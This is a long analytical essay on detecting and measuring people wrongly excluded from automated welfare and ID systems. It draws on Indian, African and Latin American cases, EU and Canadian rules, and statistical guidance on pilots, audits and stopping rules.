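Some of the survey results are encouraging. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared 189,696 simulated profiles with answers from a Chilean opinion survey. Accuracy was above 90% on questions about trust but varied considerably between questions. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59.

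In Korea, a fairly small number of real answers did better than a simulated panel. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that real answers began to outperform the panel at roughly 430 to 1,730 responses with a simple estimate, and at 250 to 860 with one statistically corrected for small samples. Adding simulated answers to the corrected estimate improved it by at most 0.7 percentage points. A team that can afford several hundred household visits may therefore gain little from simulation.

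Predicting individuals is even harder. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that none of the language models it tested beat the strongest simple prediction based on people's demographic characteristics. The models also produced differences between groups that did not exist. For finding assumptions, though, personal experience probably matters more than opinion. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean study in which simulated interviewees partly reproduced real people's opinions but not their experiences. For example, a model can produce a plausible opinion of the pension office but omit the fact that its only scanner is broken.

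Simulated users are also too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

The closest evidence on poorer countries comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. It compared the agent's success with real and simulated users at each level of difficulty. With real Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

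Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real success was 13 percentage points for white Americans who spoke standard American English. It was 19 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English and for Indians, 18 for Nigerians and 16 for Kenyans. The agent's actual success rates did not differ significantly between countries, so the simulation may be less accurate for some groups than others even when the service works similarly well for them.

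These figures are weak evidence about poor or rural people. Outside the United States, all participants were aged 18 to 34 and described themselves as at least proficient in English, and most came from an online recruitment platform. The gap could be larger for a farmer who has never used a chatbot, but Seshadri and colleagues did not test that. Current models are also stronger than GPT-4o and may imitate people better.

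A language model is more useful for suggesting obstacles, which the team can then check against records and interviews, than for measuring how common they are. Even a very good simulator can't determine how many phone numbers in a pension database belong to a pensioner's son, because that information isn't in the simulator. If the developers tell it that a widow shares a phone, they have already found the assumption that every user has their own. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026), which describes a method for simulated usability tests, similarly treats the results as support for early decisions, not as evidence that people can complete a task. It warns that some of the public complaints it uses for checking may overrepresent expert users.

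### What the review would have caught

In each case, part of the review could have found a major gap. The last column of this table lists problems that would probably have remained.

| Case | Work that could have found the gap | What could have slipped through |
|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand ration shops | Counting unlinked cards | Dealers' response when the state cut their deliveries |
| Aadhaar checks nationwide | Trying scanners with labourers and the face app with blind people | How many people fail month after month |
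| National ID in Uganda | Comparing cards issued with the adult population | How strictly each clinic would apply the rule |
| National ID in Kenya | Asking who is in the refugee register, and why | Unfair decisions by individual vetting committees |
| Brazilian benefits | Reading the electoral rules and applying on a child's behalf | Rare combinations among hundreds of undocumented scenarios |
| Togo's emergency payments | Checking phone ownership person by person | The model's greater difficulty with people who had not registered |
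| Thai eye screening | Using dimmed photographs and slow connections | Whether referred patients would make the journey |
| Language-model assistants | Changing the circumstances in a question | Assumptions in questions nobody thought to test |

These matches are easier to make in hindsight. A team in Jharkhand in 2016 might have listed 40 prerequisites, with the unlinked cards somewhere in the middle. But the team would at least have had a figure of 23% beside that item, which would have been hard to overlook.

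Most of the problems in the last column depend on how people behave once the service is running, so finding them takes a live trial. A household survey could not have revealed that ration dealers would tell customers no grain had come. A review also can't stop an owner who reads the figures and launches anyway, so it matters whether any law requires the owner to look.

### European and Canadian rules

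Two articles of the European Union's AI Act cover part of this work for high-risk systems, which include AI used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 10(4), data sets must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, to the extent its purpose requires (European Commission, *Article 10*, 2026). Developers must also have suitable practices for formulating assumptions and identifying gaps in the data. For systems that don't involve training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

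This would suit the Thai eye model, because its developers would have had a reason to include photographs taken in dim rooms. It would help the widow less, because no data set shows that her son has the phone.

The European Commission's *Article 27* comes closer to her problem. It requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. So must some other users, such as lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness. All of them must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how complaints will work, and then notify the market surveillance authority.

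An agency could meet this duty well by listing people without phones and planning an alternative for them. But the article doesn't require it to count them, and the assessment that a Kenyan court required for Huduma Namba has the same weakness. Changes made in 2026 let agencies refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment of how safely an agency stores phone numbers won't show whose numbers they are.

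The same amendments postponed both duties. Under the European Union's revised timetable, both apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as public benefits. The data rules also apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that launches a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

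The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they say they are. Both articles might therefore not cover a fingerprint check like Jharkhand's, even though people who fail it can go without food.

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) recommends more, but it is voluntary and covers only people with disabilities. Under the standard, organisations should consider the effect on disabled people before deployment and involve them in assessing the risks. They should also report the system's performance for disabled people separately, because an average can hide poor results for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of users, raising accuracy for them from 60% to 90% improves the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

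The standard also addresses what it calls statistical discrimination, which better data may not solve. People with unusual circumstances remain unusual even when the data represent them in the right proportion, so a system that learns from common patterns may still get them wrong. Organisations must therefore offer disabled people an equivalent alternative, with "equivalent availability, timeliness, cost and convenience". A manual override that required a blind pensioner to take a bus to the district office would not meet this requirement.

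OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), non-binding guidance that supports the standard, adds a comparison that any agency could use. When a new AI system offers another way into a service, the agency should compare the access that people, especially marginalized people, would actually have with and without it. For example, if an agency introduces a chatbot that answers common questions well but closes the telephone line that handled uncommon ones, people with uncommon questions may lose access to help.

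The United Nations has also published safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as national ID and payment systems. The safeguards include a principle against excluding people, and they cover identity checks that the EU's high-risk rules may miss. But governments adopt them voluntarily, so one like Uganda's could endorse the principle and still keep its card requirement.

Tucker wants regulators and auditors to treat exclusion as seriously as bias. Auditors would then have to report how many people got no result, as well as how accurate the other results were. For the Thai eye model, the headline figures would have included the rejected photographs. Her definition of exclusion still wouldn't cover people who are left out because they don't have a phone.

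### Few outside audits

Rules like these depend on someone checking the work, and most of the countries in these cases have few people to do it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 external audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. In the United Kingdom, a government study found 524 firms selling services to check AI systems.

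They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and argue that auditors will appear once someone pays for audits. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion but sets aside less than 0.5 per cent of it, at most about $21 million, for oversight. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from more spending on them. Their count may also understate the amount of scrutiny, since some of the best evidence about exclusion comes from work that few people would call an AI audit, such as the economists' household surveys in Jharkhand.

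Money wouldn't remove every obstacle to auditing these systems. In March 2020, Eticas finished an audit of a Latin American child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children. The auditors found that the system in practice detected poverty and often scored children unlike those in its training data, but their report was never published. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials refused Amnesty International access to a system that links people's records across databases, so Amnesty could publish only its methods and its findings on human rights.

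Galdon Clavell and Magaard think development banks and charities could change this, because they pay for many of these systems and could make independent evaluation a condition of funding. The condition would need to give evaluators access to the system and require the results to be published. Funders could also ask for a register of assumptions before they release the first payment. Visiting 400 pensioners costs little compared with paying 200,000 of them, and if the team removes a requirement before launch, it won't have to explain to any pensioners why they weren't paid.

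## Measuring exclusion in a pilot

A pilot can find exclusion that a pre-launch review missed if the team has a list of entitled people, compiled without using the system, and a survey of which of them received the service. System logs contain neither. If 870 of 1,000 entitled people surveyed received the service, the exclusion error rate is 13%, whatever success rate the log shows.

### What logs and spending records leave out

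Official records can mislead. When Andhra Pradesh introduced its Smartcards, government spending on the jobs programme stayed the same, which on its own would suggest that the cards had no effect, but workers were getting more money. In Jharkhand, grain deliveries fell after reconciliation began. Officials often cite such falls as proof of less theft, but families were getting less grain. Muralidharan and colleagues could correct both readings because they had matched the government's records to household surveys.

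Complaints are a much less reliable way to measure exclusion than a survey. Andhra Pradesh's leaders almost scrapped the Smartcards because local officials, who could no longer steal as easily, kept reporting malfunctions. In Jharkhand, many officials dismissed campaigners' warnings as exaggeration by people who opposed Aadhaar on principle.

Sometimes the government hasn't collected the records. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that its food department had no data on ration cards cancelled because of eKYC, an electronic check of cardholders' identity. The states run that check, so some may have counted the cancellations.

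The list of entitled people can itself have gaps. A team that samples from current ration cards will miss families whose cards the state has cancelled, so interviewers should go from house to house and apply the eligibility rules themselves. A second list helps to estimate how many entitled people the interviewers missed. Suppose interviewers find 500 entitled pensioners, village leaders name 400, and 320 people are on both lists. The leaders named 64% of the pensioners the interviewers found. If they named the same share of all entitled pensioners, the total is 400 ÷ 0.64 = 625, and 45 people are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, because people whom village leaders overlook are also easier for interviewers to miss.

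The survey must also separate new failures from old ones. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a large Indian survey from 2019 in which 1.5% missed out on rations because of problems with Aadhaar and 3.2% for other reasons. In the rural jobs programme, 1% missed out because of Aadhaar and 31% for other reasons. Blaming the new check for everyone who went without would badly overstate its effect. Asking people why they went without only partly solves this, because many don't know. Comparing the pilot area with similar places that don't have the check avoids the problem.

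### Four pilot designs

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the system produces decisions, but nobody acts on them | Entitled applicants whom it would refuse | People who would stay away, and changes in how staff behave | Staff decide every case as before, and nobody loses a benefit |
| Parallel routes: the old route stays open beside the new one | People who keep using the old route | Whether they can't use the new route or just prefer the old one | Two systems to staff |
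| Random order: a lottery decides which areas start first | The whole effect on who gets the benefit | Small effects, and the reasons for them | Thousands of interviews, and some people may lose out |
| Rechecking refusals: staff decide a random sample again | Wrong refusals, and the faulty rule or record behind each | People who never applied | A few hundred reviews, usually after the harm |

Shadow running suits software that decides claims. If staff and software disagree on 600 of 10,000 claims, reviewers can concentrate on those 600. They should also check some of the other 9,400, because staff and software may rely on the same wrong record. The method is weaker when the system changes people's incentives. During a shadow run, many Jharkhand dealers would have kept serving customers whom the scanner rejected, and would have stopped only when they began to lose grain by doing so.

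Parallel routes protect people during the pilot, as long as the old route is really open. If 15% of pensioners still use it after six months, interviewers can visit some of them to find out why.

Introducing a system in random order is the best way to measure its whole effect, because the comparison includes people who stayed at home. Introducing it in stages without a lottery or a survey gives much weaker evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a study by Barnwal (2019) of India's cooking-gas subsidy. The government introduced Aadhaar-based payments in 89 districts in six phases, then unexpectedly withdrew them. Household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11–14% under the new system and recovered after the withdrawal. Much of the fall probably reflected a drop in fraud, since black-market prices moved as expected if fewer cylinders were reaching illegal buyers. But nobody had matched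 sales to what households received, so some of the fall may have been entitled families going without.

A cautious team could start with a shadow run, then roll the system out in random order while keeping the old route open, and recheck refusals for as long as the system operates.

### How many people to survey

If nobody in a sample of n people has a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. So even if a test on 300 people finds no failures, the true failure rate could be near 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, a team would need to test about 3,000 people and find no failures.

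Averages from a large sample can also hide a small group. A random sample of 1,000 people includes only about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If about half of them fail, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range runs from 36% to 64%, which is too wide to show whether a repair has helped.

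The remedy is to oversample, which means interviewing more people from the groups at risk than their numbers would justify. With 400 interviews in the small group and 600 elsewhere, the standard error for the group falls to 2.5 points at no extra cost. The team then has to weight the results back to the real population. If 50% of the group and 2% of everyone else fail, the overall rate is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%.

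Simply counting the failures in this sample would give 21%.

The team can oversample a group only if it knows who is in it before the interviews. Jharkhand's ration records showed which cards had no Aadhaar number, so a pilot there could have drawn 400 unlinked households from a list. No list shows who has worn fingerprints, but age and occupation are reasonable first criteria for finding them.

Comparing areas with and without a system takes more interviews. Suppose 5% of people normally go without and the new check raises this to 7.4%, an increase of the size found in Jharkhand. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,600 independent people on each side. But people who use the same shop share a scanner and a dealer, so their results tend to be alike. If the team interviews m people per shop and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample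 has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 people per shop and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and the team needs about 3,900 people on each side. Interviewing ten people per shop would reduce this to about 2,300, but the interviewers would have to visit about 230 shops on each side instead of 130.

### The cancelled ration cards of Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana refused and cancelled ration cards for years before checking those decisions. Families can't have a card if they own a four-wheeled vehicle, run certain businesses or have a member with a regular job. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes Samagra Vedika, a system that searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible. The state tried it in the ration system in 2016 and was using it for most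 of its welfare schemes by 2018.

The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so searching for exact matches would miss many true ones. Amnesty International (2024) explains the general technique for linking such records, called entity resolution. Software first sets aside pairs of records that plainly belong to different people. It compares the remaining pairs on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and scores how likely each pair is to describe the same person. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as matches, and the software groups the matching records together. Lowering the threshold misses fewer real car owners but links more poor families to strangers' cars.

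A simple calculation shows how much the threshold depends on whose losses count. Let q be the probability that the car really belongs to the family, F the cost of feeding an ineligible family and H the harm of cutting off an entitled one. Cancelling the card does less expected damage than keeping it only if

q > H ÷ (H + F).

If H is nine times F, officials should be more than 90% sure before cancelling. If they count only the government's money, H is zero, and even a very weak match is enough to cancel. Amnesty International doesn't know where Telangana set its threshold, but points out that a state that has paid for such a system needs to find enough fraud to justify it.

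Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and in 2021 the authorities refused the family a card. With help from a charity, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then refused her on the grounds of income, although her family was under the limit, according to the Pulitzer Center report.

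Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations, since the ration system didn't use it until 2016. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under a 2016 national directive, a total of 1.9 million according to the order (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges told the state it could not cancel cards before verifying them.

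About 492,000 people applied to have their cases reviewed. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These figures don't establish the Pulitzer Center report's conclusion that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly cancelled. The true share could be lower, because people who really owned a car had less reason to apply and some families may have become eligible since 2016. It could also be higher, because the figures leave out families who had moved away or never heard about the review, and the officials doing it could repeat the original mistake.

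The 15,471 approvals are less than 1% of all the cancelled cards. If 7.5% of the remaining applications also succeeded, the total would be about 37,000. If the same rate applied to all 1.9 million cards, the total would be about 143,000. The state had said it attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, but we can't work out how many people were wrongly cut off from that figure either, because 5% of all the families it searched for would be far more people than 5% of those it cut off.

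A random sample would have narrowed this range considerably. If interviewers had visited 1,000 of the cancelled households and found 75 wrongly cut off, the true share would probably have been between 6% and 9%. They would also have had to report the families they couldn't trace. If they had found 60 wrong cancellations and failed to trace 150 families, the share within the sample could have been anything from 6% to 21%. Families are easiest to trace before a cancellation, and become harder to trace as time passes after it.

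Interviewers can do all this without seeing the software. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika by feeding invented records into the developer's general-purpose matching product, and gave up because access cost too much. In *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, Shrivastava (2024) recounts filing more than 50 requests for public records with a colleague and still having to piece together the error figures from court and state assembly documents. A few interviewers with a list of cancelled cards could have produced better figures. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the state was using the same technology to decide new applications.

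### Regular rechecks in the United States

US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 431.812 Review procedures*) require states to periodically review at least 200 decisions to refuse or end coverage under Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and at least 200 under its counterpart for children. The reviewers must work separately from the staff who decide eligibility. If 10% of the decisions in a sample of 200 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to compare small groups.

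The rule counts a refusal as an error only if the state misapplied its own documented policies, so it misses people excluded by a bad policy that was applied correctly. A similar review in Jharkhand could have approved every refusal of a woman with an unlinked card. To find specification gaps, reviewers have to check whether the person was entitled to the benefit, and visit her if the file doesn't show it.

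The American food aid programme, SNAP, also reviews refusals. Its better-known payment error rate covers only households that received benefits. A separate measure covers households whose benefits the state denied, ended or suspended, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts it at 44.5% for the 2023 financial year. That figure includes cases where the letter was late or unclear. The decision was wrong in 17% of cases. In 2024 the combined rate was 43.8%, ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). A state could lower its combined rate by sending clearer letters while making just as many wrong decisions, so a pilot should report wrong decisions separately.

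### When to stop a rollout

A stopping rule is a written commitment to halt the rollout if exclusion passes a set level. The team should agree on it before launch, before anyone has a disappointing result to explain away. The rule needs a numerical threshold, a named person who can order the halt, and a working alternative for people to use afterwards. For example, halting a ration check should mean going back to the paper list, since closing the shops would make things worse.

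For example, suppose a team interviews 300 entitled people every month and stops the rollout if ten or more went without their entitlement because of the new system. If the true rate of exclusion is 1%, the chance of stopping in any month is about 0.1%. If it is 5%, the chance is more than 90%. Stopping at seven would catch problems sooner, but with a true rate of 1% it would also halt the rollout in about one year out of three. That may be acceptable where going back to the old route is easy.

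This rule would probably not have stopped the first phase in Jharkhand. The average rise was 2.4 percentage points, so a sample of 300 households would have had only about a 19% chance each month of including ten or more cases. In a sample of 300 households with unlinked cards, where the rise was 10 points, the team would have expected about 30 cases, and the rule would almost certainly have stopped the rollout. The team therefore needs a separate sample and limit for each group at risk.

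The rollout must also be slow enough for the survey's results to influence it. If interviews take two months to organise and analyse, a state that equips nearly all its shops in six months will have converted about a third of them before it gets its first results.

### Overrides as a warning signal

If staff record the date, place and reason for each override, the records show where the check is failing and for whom. When everyone at one shop suddenly needs an override, the scanner has probably broken. If the same few people need one every month, their fingerprints may be unreadable.

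A lack of overrides can also be a bad sign. If 2% of customers normally need one each month, a shop with 300 customers should record about six a month, and the chance of recording none in a month is 0.2%. The dealer is probably turning people away or serving them off the books. The records are also unreliable if staff find overrides too much trouble. In Telangana, officials could follow Samagra Vedika's decision without explanation, but had to give reasons and evidence to go against it. A low number of overrides there could reflect the paperwork more than the system's accuracy.

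A dishonest dealer can pretend the scanner has failed, sell the grain and record an override. Evidence from the gas subsidy gives this concern some support. Black-market fuel prices fell by 13–19% after the government withdrew Aadhaar-based payments, which suggests that people had gone back to diverting subsidised cylinders. In Andhra Pradesh, leakage seems to have fallen only among people enrolled for Smartcards, so those whom agents paid by hand may have lost as much as before. Local officials there also exaggerated the system's faults out of self-interest, and they could overuse an override for the same reason.

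But withdrawing the gas check removed it for everyone, while an override removes it for a few people. Andhra Pradesh's total leakage also fell sharply despite its generous overrides. So overrides probably allow some fraud, but far less than a useful check prevents.

How many people an override exempts from authentication depends partly on when staff may use it. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a survey in Rajasthan in which fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed authentication on the first attempt, but about 96% passed within four. Allowing an override after one failure would exempt most beneficiaries from the check. Allowing it after four failures would exempt about 4%, or ten people at a shop serving 250.

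Inspectors can then contact a few of those people and ask whether they received their grain. Suppose a dealer records 40 overrides in a month and invents 20 of them. If an inspector contacts five of the 40 people listed, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one invented entry is about 98%. If only four entries are invented each month, the chance is 43% in one month but 81% over three months of checks. The inspector needs to visit people who have no phone, since they are among those most likely to need an override.

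### Why pilots in well-run districts mislead

Governments have good reason to start pilots where staff are capable and the signal is strong, because early faults are easier to fix there. But fewer people in those places lack the prerequisites. In a pilot district where only 3% of cards were unlinked, the same harm that unlinked households suffered in Jharkhand would have shown up as an average rise of 0.3 points instead of 2.3.

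The team can correct for this by weighting the result for unlinked households by their true share of the state's households, but only if the pilot included enough of them. A sample of 300 from that district would contain about nine. Even with a large enough sample, the correction assumes that unlinked families fare equally badly everywhere. In Krishna, the wealthy Andhra Pradesh district with manual approvals, 70% of ration recipients told researchers that the Aadhaar system was better than the old one. In Jharkhand villages with online checks, 64% of households that had used the machines wanted the state to discontinue them.

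A pilot at a single site can't show how much results vary between places. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* describes an attendance app that requires workers to upload two location-tagged selfies a day to be paid. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India asked whether the government had run a pilot before launching the app, and was first told it had not. Months later, a token pilot appeared at one site.

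A more useful pilot would choose its districts by lottery and add a few where the team expects trouble, such as those with poor signals or many unlinked cards. Every pilot district should get the same support that the rest of the country will get. If engineers repair a pilot shop's scanner within a day, but other shops will wait months as Bandaveedhi did, the government should either budget for fast repairs everywhere or run the pilot with slow repairs while keeping the paper list open.
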